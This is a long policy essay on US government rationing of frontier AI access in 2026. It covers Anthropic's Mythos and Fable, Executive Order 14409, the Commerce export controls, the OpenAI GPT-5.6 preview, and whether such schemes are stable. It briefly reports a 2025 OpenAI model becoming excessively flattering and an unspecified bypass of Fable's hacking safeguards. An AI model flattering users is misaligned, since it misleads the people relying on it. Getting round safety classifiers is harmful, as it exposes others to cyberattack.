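# Can government rationing of the most powerful AI models be stable?

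## How the US government came to decide who may use the strongest models

In 2026 the United States government began to influence, and for a few weeks to decide, which organisations could use the most capable AI models. A rationing scheme is any arrangement in which a government decides who may use such models, when, and on what terms. One argument is that these schemes become harder to sustain as people come to believe the models are more powerful, because the more a company expects to gain from access, or to lose when a competitor has it, the harder it will lobby, sue or manoeuvre to change the scheme. A scheme is stable when no party able to change or evade it would gain by doing so, given what the others are doing. Whether AI rationing can be stable in this sense depends partly on what it has consisted of so far. The record covers only April to December 2026, and officials improvised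 much of what they did in that period.

### Models and access

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The term has no fixed threshold. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, compares a model with the best systems of its day, so a model can lose its frontier status as better ones appear. The think tank counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders.

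Customers almost never hold a copy of such a model. It runs in data centres, and they send it requests over the internet through an app such as ChatGPT or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software call the model. Every request passes through machines that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can cut off one customer, or all of them, at short notice. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it themselves.

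Access also comes in different levels. Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable, the version for general use, uses classifiers (smaller AI systems) to screen conversations and block apparent requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos has fewer of these safeguards and is available only to selected organisations. The two are equivalent for most work but very different for security research.

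The trouble began with security research. Most software contains flaws that its makers have not noticed, and finding one takes the same work whether the finder plans to report it for repair or use it to break in. A model that is very good at finding flaws therefore helps whoever has it first. If defenders get it a few months early, they can patch their systems before attackers have an equivalent tool, so the order in which people get access matters for national security.

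### Anthropic's list and the White House's objection

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Staff had used it to find thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Under Project Glasswing, its plan for using the model defensively, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and said it would later charge $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

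Anthropic was talking to US officials about the model at the time, but it decided who was on the list itself, using a seller's ordinary freedom to choose its customers. Organisations that wanted to join spent the next two months lobbying the company, as Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Around the end of April, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos any further, the Wall Street Journal reported. The newsletter Transformer, in *Government control of AI has begun*, relayed two apparent reasons. Officials feared that malicious users would gain access to the model's hacking ability, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers while also supplying the government. The second reason concerns the government's own supply as a large customer rather than public safety.

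No statute gave the White House power to block the expansion. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, and that the government's leverage was the threat of worsening a relationship already strained by the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic seems to have waited, for about a month if the newspaper's account is right. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed several weeks of close collaboration with partners, the security industry and the US government.

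Anthropic expected the scarcity to be temporary, and predicted in the June announcement that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Axios had already written in early May, in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day, 2 June. He had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the ceremony after inviting AI executives to it, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Among other changes, the signed order cut the government's early look at new models from a maximum of 90 days to 30; some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis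 by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The full text is in the Federal Register, under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 is the part about access, and it sets up the following procedure:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models". A classified set of tests of hacking ability supplies the threshold.
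- A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development falls in that category.
- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government may then work together to select those partners, who get the model early.

The 30 days cover only the period before release to partners. The order envisages access going first to the government, then to selected organisations, and then to everyone else. It sets no limit on how long the selected organisations may have the model before the public does.

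Every step is voluntary for the developer. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This means that section 3 creates no new power to license. Officials and journalists have often treated the clause as a ban on licensing, but it leaves in place any power that an agency already holds under another law, and section 5(a) expressly preserves such powers. Section 5(c) also rules out any right to enforce the order in court, so a company that a developer and the government leave off a partner list cannot sue under the order alone.

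In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the Congressional Research Service noted that the order itself does not define "covered frontier model". It added that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

### June: two models, two kinds of restriction

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. On 12 June, ten days after the order was signed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models, using a power that the order had not changed. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

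The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets Commerce demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated a model as a controlled technology or remote use of a model as an export. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had indicated that remote use was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence,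 given the models' reported abilities, but called it unprecedented to use that concern to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations. His second letter, described in Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for the entities named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Quartz (2026) reported that it covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, while *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported more than 100 companies and institutions. This was the year's clearest case of rationing, because a cabinet secretary, citing a statute, approved named users of a particular model.

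The controls ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Lutnick announced on X that neither model needed an export licence any longer, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 went back on general sale the next day. Some earlier users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer, although the law no longer restricted their access. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had restored access for the US organisations approved on 26 June and was still coordinating with the government over the wider set of domestic and international partners. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* set out plans for a wider group of users.

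OpenAI's case happened at the same time and involved no legal order. On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked the company to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. The technology publication The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

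The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI's public wording was milder than the memo. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a limited release, at the government's request, to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The company also objected to the arrangement, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said that it sent names to the government, which gave feedback, and that the first users had government approval.

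Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners took part. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, evaluated the model. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions. It made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

No one involved pointed to a legal power to hold GPT-5.6 back, and the framework the executive order called for was not due until August. OpenAI's own rules did not require the delay either. The company had found that Sol, the strongest version, fell short of "Critical", the highest level for hacking capability in its Preparedness Framework (its internal system for classifying dangerous abilities). OpenAI favoured a phased release as a precaution, since such tests can miss ways of combining a model with other tools. But Altman wrote on X that the company had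 planned an open launch until the government asked for a limited one.

### Did the government approve the release?

On 8 July, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. A White House official rejected that description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." By this account, companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official cited the executive order's clause on licensing and called any testing or meetings with government experts voluntary.

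Altman's memo, OpenAI's remarks to Fortune about approved customers, and Altman's later account of how clearance came about are evidence against this. He named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the officials involved, and described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

The two versions conflict less than they seem to. The official was right that OpenAI did not legally need a permit for GPT-5.6, but the statement leaves out much of what happened. OpenAI wanted to launch openly, held back because officials asked, submitted the names of its customers, and opened sales after the officials had finished. The statement would also have been plainly false of Mythos 5 two weeks earlier, when Lutnick used an annex to decide who could have the model without a licence.

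Critics call the result de facto licensing, meaning that firms need official approval in practice although no law requires it. The Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's consent two weeks later was voluntary in name only. The think tank firmly opposes the administration, but Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, was already describing "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" when the White House objected to the wider release of Mythos in the spring.

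OpenAI's motive is hard to prove. The company said it went along with the request because doing so offered "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That is far from an admission of duress, but it implies that OpenAI expected a refusal to cause delay. If so, it had a reason to treat the request as a requirement.

### From improvisation to a framework

The executive order had also called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the government launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. The order directs the Treasury to form it with the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm the ones that participants find and get patches out in order of priority. The order gives the clearinghouse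 no authority over who may use a model. But a neighbouring clause directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate, so the government was taking on a role in distributing models as well as restricting access to them.

The administration finished the voluntary review framework on 1 August, the order's deadline, but did not publish it. It was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it on 10 September and when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) appeared on 13 October. Conner's list of unknowns included which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.) The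 public knows the framework's scope only from the June order, which says that it concerns models whose hacking ability passes the NSA's classified threshold and that developers enter it by choice.

The big releases of early September went very differently from that of GPT-5.6. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and classed it in the accompanying safety report as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026). This means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws "across well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*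 (2026). OpenAI had slowed the release on its own initiative to add safety tests. It gave the model first to organisations in its Daybreak access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API developers within days, but kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers.

So the model that OpenAI rated as more dangerous went from first partners to paying customers in days, while the one it rated as less dangerous had taken nearly two weeks. Better safeguards may explain part of the difference. Officials may also have finished their review before the launch, as the order allows, in which case the government's role in the release would have been hidden from the public but no smaller. Because the framework is unpublished, it is difficult to say which explanation matters more.

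On 29 September the administration added the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is its new name for AI in general). *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), from a law firm, describes the Accord as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with the president. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These promises concern how the companies check themselves and do not determine which customers get a model.

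### Who decides in December 2026

As of early December, the developers again decide day to day who may use their models. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, to ordinary customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company limits that model to organisations it has vetted. It runs one programme for security teams and another for life scientists, because the model's skill in biology now raises similar concerns to its skill in hacking. Since 6 October the security programme has had three tiers of access, and the members of Project Glasswing are moving into one of them. Anthropic's terms for Mythos 5.2 mention no government list and no official approval of individual customers.

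The government now exerts most of its influence before a model reaches customers. In June, as the export controls were lifted, Anthropic pledged to give designated officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards meant to contain it, so that they can test both before a broad release. It also asked for rules firmer than its own pledge, set down in "strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers". The Commerce Department withdrew the June controls after reassessing the risk of diversion. Mayer Brown warned that the reasoning behind them could reach well beyond one company, because if remote use of a model counts as an export, any firm that sells AI over the internet to foreign customers could receive a similar letter.

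## The argument, premise by premise

### What counts as stable

A rationing scheme is stable if no party would gain by changing or evading it. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. The parties include officials as well as companies, so a scheme is unstable if the government would gain by rewriting its list next month. A party gains if the benefits of changing or evading the scheme outweigh drawbacks such as legal fees, penalties and the loss of officials' goodwill.

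A bad rule can be stable under this definition, and a good rule can be unstable. Suppose a law gives one favoured company the sole right to use a model, and nobody else has the votes, legal standing or technical means to get around it. That rule may do great harm, but it is stable because no one can gain by fighting it. Now suppose that only hospitals and power companies may use a dangerous model for its first two months, so that they can repair their systems, but any other firm can buy access through a foreign reseller at little risk. Every excluded firm gains by evading this rule, so it is unstable even before the first one tries.

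Stability is also different from duration. A two-month head start that everybody accepts and that ends on schedule is stable while it lasts, and an unstable scheme can survive for years if people are slow to notice that they could gain by breaking it. The export controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, but that alone does not prove they were unstable, since the Commerce Department lifted them after reassessing the risk.

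A rationing scheme can also be stable without being fair. Social scientists call a society a "limited-access order" when elites keep others out of the best economic and political positions, and those elites have strong reason to maintain it. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, suggests that large banks, public-sector unions and regulated professions such as law have arguably become such elites in the United States.

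Even a stable scheme may do little for safety. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that people inside a company can misuse a model before its release, or it can leak to adversaries. A customer list that everyone obeyed would not reduce either risk.

### The five premises

No one appears to have published the whole argument in one place. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) comes closest, concluding that access to frontier AI is "becoming too valuable to leave to opaque government discretion". But that is a judgement about what officials ought to do, whereas the argument is a prediction about whether their decisions will hold. It can be reconstructed from several writers as follows, where the "prize" is whatever a party believes it would gain by getting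 access, by keeping access exclusive or by having a rival blocked:

1. Interested parties believe that the best model brings a very large, perhaps permanent, advantage.
2. Officials allocate access by discretion, meaning case by case and without published, binding criteria.
3. Those who miss out or have to wait can contest the allocation by lobbying, suing, prompting official action against a rival or going around the scheme.
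4. The larger the prize, the more they will spend on doing so.
5. The forces that hold the scheme in place do not grow as fast.

Therefore, the more powerful people believe AI to be, the less stable the scheme.

A scheme is either stable or not, so "less stable" here means closer to the point at which somebody gains by contesting it. Suppose a bank values early access to a model at $10 million and thinks a lobbying campaign has a one in ten chance of securing it. The campaign is then worth $1 million to the bank. If it would cost $2 million, including the damage to relations with officials, the bank does not lobby. If the bank comes to value access at $100 million, the same campaign is worth $10 million and the bank lobbies. But if officials, alarmed by the same model, also punish lobbying more severely, so that the campaign now costs $12 million, the bank again does not lobby. A bigger prize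 is therefore not enough to establish the conclusion, and premise 5 must also be true.

### Where the premises come from

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a version of the first premise in an essay on 14 June, two days after the export controls began. The essay was titled "A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", according to IBTimes UK's *Satya Nadella Warns Against AI Future*. Nadella feared that a few models would absorb the expertise of entire industries and capture all the economic returns, in which case "the political economy will simply not tolerate it". He was writing about the market power of AI developers, but his argument also applies to government rationing if a short list of approved users would concentrate the gains in a similar way.

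Nadella's historical example is weaker than it looks. He compared the danger to the way outsourcing hollowed out industrial economies. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery replied that this hollowing out did happen, so Nadella's essay might be "a prophecy" instead of a warning. Thompson added that Microsoft could be one of the companies harmed, which gave Nadella a reason to warn about the danger. If the political economy tolerated the losses from globalisation for decades, it might tolerate large losses from AI too.

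Another reason for the belief that an advantage could be permanent is that the leading companies think they are close to fully automating AI research and development, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*. If they are right, whoever has the best model can use it to build the next one sooner. Anthropic's staff were using Fable and Mythos for much of this work, while safeguards in Fable kept outsiders from doing the same.

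The GPT-5.6 preview is a good example of official discretion. The government struck some companies outside America off OpenAI's list of proposed users, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*. The Economist also doubted that the classified tests planned for August would clarify matters, since only a handful of people at the developers had the security clearances to see them. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that when the framework was finished, the large companies got to read it and open-source developers mostly did not. Premise 2 fits the summer of 2026 better than December, when developers again choose most of their own customers.

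In late June, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, predicted in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* that the White House would keep deciding what to release, to whom and when, with somewhat more formal procedures arriving within weeks or months. He expected Anthropic to face more suspicion than OpenAI, officials to use access as leverage for other things, and Congress to take a long time to write any of this into law. He concluded that the regime was "here to stay, and things will only get crazier". This is only partly a prediction of instability, because he expected the government's role to persist while its individual decisions remained erratic.

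In May, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Cut Off* that people would compete for access to frontier models because security, computing power and government policy would make it scarce. Another copy of ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing, but each additional user of a frontier model takes up expensive chips that could be serving someone else. Efficiency gains do not solve this, because they make last year's model cheap while the newest one keeps getting more expensive. Leicht expected most start-ups to get restricted products, and only the few that could afford lawyers and lobbyists to get direct access.

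Others may go around the scheme. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told The Economist that many companies had prepared to switch to Chinese open-weight models if there was further disruption. These models were roughly six to ten months behind the American ones and much cheaper. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that by August the White House itself planned to exempt lower-cost open models from vetting. Mowshowitz thought that the government could stop most use of open models by pressuring any firm with an American presence. Without help from other countries, it could not stop a determined person from running one at home or renting a server in China.

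Premise 4 comes from the study of rent-seeking, which means spending resources to win a larger share of existing gains instead of producing something. In an article on crony capitalism, Munger and Villarreal-Diaz quote the economist Randall Holcombe's view that the more a government is involved in an economy, the more business profits depend on political favour. If firms competed fully for favours, they should spend nearly as much on lobbying as the favours are worth, but the economist Gordon Tullock observed that they spend far less. In Conversations with Tyler's *Steve Teles and Brink Lindsey on The Captured Economy (BONUS)*, the political scientist Steve Teles suggests that part of the reason is political institutions, which Tullock's model omits. Premise 4 requires only that spending rise with the value of the favours, but Tullock's observation is a reason to doubt that it rises in proportion.

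The fifth premise has the least support. The evidence for it is mostly that the people running the scheme in mid-2026 were few and divided. The Economist reported that senior staff were leaving the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had led on policy, and that the Commerce Department had little technical expertise. In *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, Mowshowitz described Commerce as fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. A determined government could fix much of this by hiring people and settling who is in charge.

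### What people believe about a model

Premises 1 and 4 are about what companies and officials believe. A company can only set its lobbying budget by its estimate of what a model is worth, and officials can only set restrictions by their estimate of the danger. A claim by a developer or an official can therefore destabilize a rationing scheme even if it is false.

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, blamed the new scrutiny on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The AI researcher Nathan Lambert made a similar complaint in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* (2026), estimating that this style of government control would have arrived 6 to 12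 months later without Anthropic's constant comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons.

That figure is a guess, and nobody can test what would have happened in 2026 without the comparisons. Mowshowitz thought that officials were reacting, however clumsily, to a real problem. But officials' beliefs about capability clearly mattered with GPT-5.6. An Axios source said the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's customers had to wait whether or not the model matched Mythos. Mowshowitz suspected that it fell slightly short, while The Economist reported that it beat Mythos on some benchmarks.

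Expectations about later models matter too. Thompson thinks people who said Mythos was too weak to justify the export controls were missing the point, because the next model or the one after it would be strong enough.

Beliefs can also make a contest less intense. For example, Anthropic's prediction that other companies would soon have comparable models gives a firm left off the list a reason to wait instead of fighting. In late June Axios reported two evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Anyone who believed them would value a place on a list of cyber defenders less. Customers can check claims like these by trying the models, so false ones may not last long. The belief that a small lead today will become permanent is much harder to check, and it adds the most to the value of the prize.

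### Three kinds of contestant

A developer mainly wants to sell. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, described the economics in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026). Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, and the developer recovers much of the cost in the few months before competitors catch up and margins shrink, so "every week of delay" cuts into its income. Mowshowitz thought the first few weeks of delay would do little harm, because developers need time to prepare a launch anyway, but that delays of several months would erode America's lead over China.

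Customers want access, and much of its value to them depends on who else has it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* said membership of the trusted partner programme might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank that can use a model its rivals cannot has an advantage over them as well as a better defence against hackers. It would lose that advantage, though not the defence, if officials admitted its rivals. Companies already on a list may therefore support the scheme because access is scarce, even though outsiders resent that scarcity.

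A company may want a competitor blocked, and can gain from this without ever using the model. Amazon's part in the June export controls shows how quickly a report from one company can bring official action against another. According to Axios, Amazon told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic later had 90 minutes to take its models down. It is doubtful that Amazon was acting as a competitor, since it invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it also stood to lose from the ban. Lambert could not see why Amazon had gone directly to the White House.

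These differences make it hard for officials to satisfy everyone with a single concession. A faster and wider release pleases the developer and most customers, but it is the opposite of what a competitor seeking a block wants.

### Power may strengthen the government too

A more powerful model also gives the government more reason to keep control. Thompson's March essay in Stratechery, *Anthropic and Alignment*, is as much a source for this objection as for the argument. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had responded by ordering that the company be designated a supply-chain risk. Thompson thought such a conflict was to be expected. Amodei had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson took the comparison literally.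 If AI is that important, he argued, a company that dictates how the military may use it is building a rival centre of power. Either the company would then have to accept a subservient position, or the government would have to destroy it or remove its chief executive. On this reasoning, more powerful AI makes conflict more likely, but it also makes the government more likely to win.

Leicht took the point further in *Locked Down* in August, writing that anyone who believes in truly powerful AI "must imagine that lockdown can be stable". A government that controls the chips and the best models can use those models to watch for developers who are catching up, widen its lead over them and monitor how people use advanced chips. Rulers could not use the printing press in a comparable way to stop other people from printing. Leicht also expected developers to comply, because they depend on the government's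 goodwill and are increasingly frightened of their own products. He cited Sacks's campaign against the June executive order as evidence that resistance achieves little, since it won only a short postponement and a shorter review. But the campaign cut the review by two-thirds, which was a substantial concession.

If Leicht is right, premise 5 is false, because the forces holding the scheme in place grow at least as fast as the prize. Yet a government could firmly control AI and still face constant fights over who gets it. Leicht expects companies to have to ask permission at every stage and to receive answers that "sellers or buyers" can't predict. A company that has been refused has a reason to keep pressing for access as long as the answer might change.

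## Is the most powerful model a winner-take-all asset?

A contest is winner-take-all when a small lead brings nearly all the gains and the losers cannot recover later. An auction for a month's advertising space meets only the first condition. The winner gets all the space, but the losers can bid again next month, so bidders have little reason to treat any one auction as a fight for survival.

People who call the best AI model a winner-take-all asset may have any of four claims in mind, and each needs different evidence:

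- AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve the market more cheaply than two. If so, developers should be dropping out and investors should be refusing to fund new ones.
- Users improve the product. The company with the most customers collects the most data, builds the best model and so attracts more customers. If so, the most widely used model should stay the best one.
- A lead compounds, because AI speeds up AI research. If so, followers should fall further behind in time, with a gap of six months growing to nine and then twelve.
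- The best model gives its owner a decisive military or political advantage. To establish this, someone would have to identify a use of the model that opponents cannot counter before they catch up, and that lets the owner stop them from ever catching up.

### Training costs and user data

A developer spends heavily on training a model and comparatively little on each answer it gives. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, and some estimates for GPT-5 reach $1 billion. The law professor Tejas Narechania has argued that the average cost of an answer keeps falling as a model serves more people, which favours one large supplier. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can produce the whole quantity for less than two firms would spend if they split it. Narechania also thinks that the first company to bring a product to market has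 an advantage in data, because it can learn from real customers before any competitor can.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, reject both arguments. On costs, they reply that the $1 billion needed to train a model is small compared with the demand for AI. They put the cost of running ChatGPT for its more than 900 million users at perhaps $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025 at over $13 billion. On those figures, a second company that won half the market would take in $6.5 billion and spend about $3.5 billion on training and running its model. The numbers are rough and leave out research, and OpenAI was losing money overall. One firm would still be cheaper than two, since the second has to pay for its own training, but the saving is too small to drive the second firm out, as it would have to be for the premise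 to hold.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that companies close behind the leader can spend far less than it does. The training cost of a given level of ability halves about every eight months, so a $1 billion training run should cost about $125 million two years later. Ability also rises slowly with computing power, so a slightly weaker model costs far less than the best one. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was much better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure excludes the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

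Goldstein and Salib think user data has lost most of its importance because developers now train models differently. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with answers that a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Developers therefore need well-designed practice problems more than records of customers' conversations. Too much training on users' approval can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became excessively flattering. They concede that user data might matter again for jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. This exception could grow as companies give models longer and messier work.

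The lead has also changed often. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model within the past few years. In 2017 Google had the money, the computing power and the transformer, the newly invented design behind today's language models, yet two start-ups overtook it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) into a single index, on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 on 16 April. In Epoch AI's data for 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared on 19 February, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro passed it two weeks later. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but leading for a few weeks did not stop competitors from catching up.

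With only three leading companies, however, competition gives customers limited protection. They can turn to another seller if one refuses them, but not if the government asks all three to hold back.

Competition among developers also affects who benefits from AI. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy in 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but keep only 1% of it as profit, because rivals force their prices down. Nearly all the benefit then goes to other people. In such a world, a customer might lose far more from being cut off than the developer would from losing that customer.

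### Does a lead compound?

The essay deals with market power and does not consider whether a lead in AI speeds up a company's own research. Anthropic, which provides the best public figures on this, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites this rise and a similar one at OpenAI, where the AI agents working for an average researcher went from doing half a working day's work each day to doing 5.7 working days' work. Anthropic also reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the code its staff contributed in September.

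These shares don't directly measure how much faster the company works. Suppose Claude does 26% of the work instantly and for free, and people do the other 74% at their old pace. If staff move to the remaining work, the company finishes projects at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. By the same reasoning, a 90% share would allow a tenfold increase, so a great deal depends on whether the share keeps rising as it did between February and August. The gain could be larger if Claude does useful work that nobody would have done otherwise. It could also be smaller, because experiments need scarce chips however fast someone writes the code for them. Anthropic's 26% is itself uncertain because it relies on ratings by the company's own models.

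Faster research does not by itself make a lead permanent. If two companies' models improve at the same exponential rate and one company is six months behind, the absolute difference between their models grows every month, but the follower still reaches the leader's present level in six months. The delay grows only if the leader improves at a faster rate. A compounding lead should therefore be measurable as an increase in the number of months followers are behind.

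### How far behind the followers are

Most of these measurements compare closed American models with open-weight models, which mostly come from China. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better, meaning that chance could explain any lead it had. The gap averaged four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

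The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring using a method from school examinations that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together (CAISI, 2026). A second CAISI assessment covered GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from 70 short tasks and from longer attacks on simulated company networks. The most recent comparison of hacking ability, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dates from October.

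| Source and date | Models tested | Abilities | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

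The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance and included questions that developers had never seen. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones, so Epoch thinks its own estimate may be too low. It may also be too low because American companies do not always release their best models, so someone inside Anthropic or OpenAI may be further ahead of the public than any of these figures suggest.

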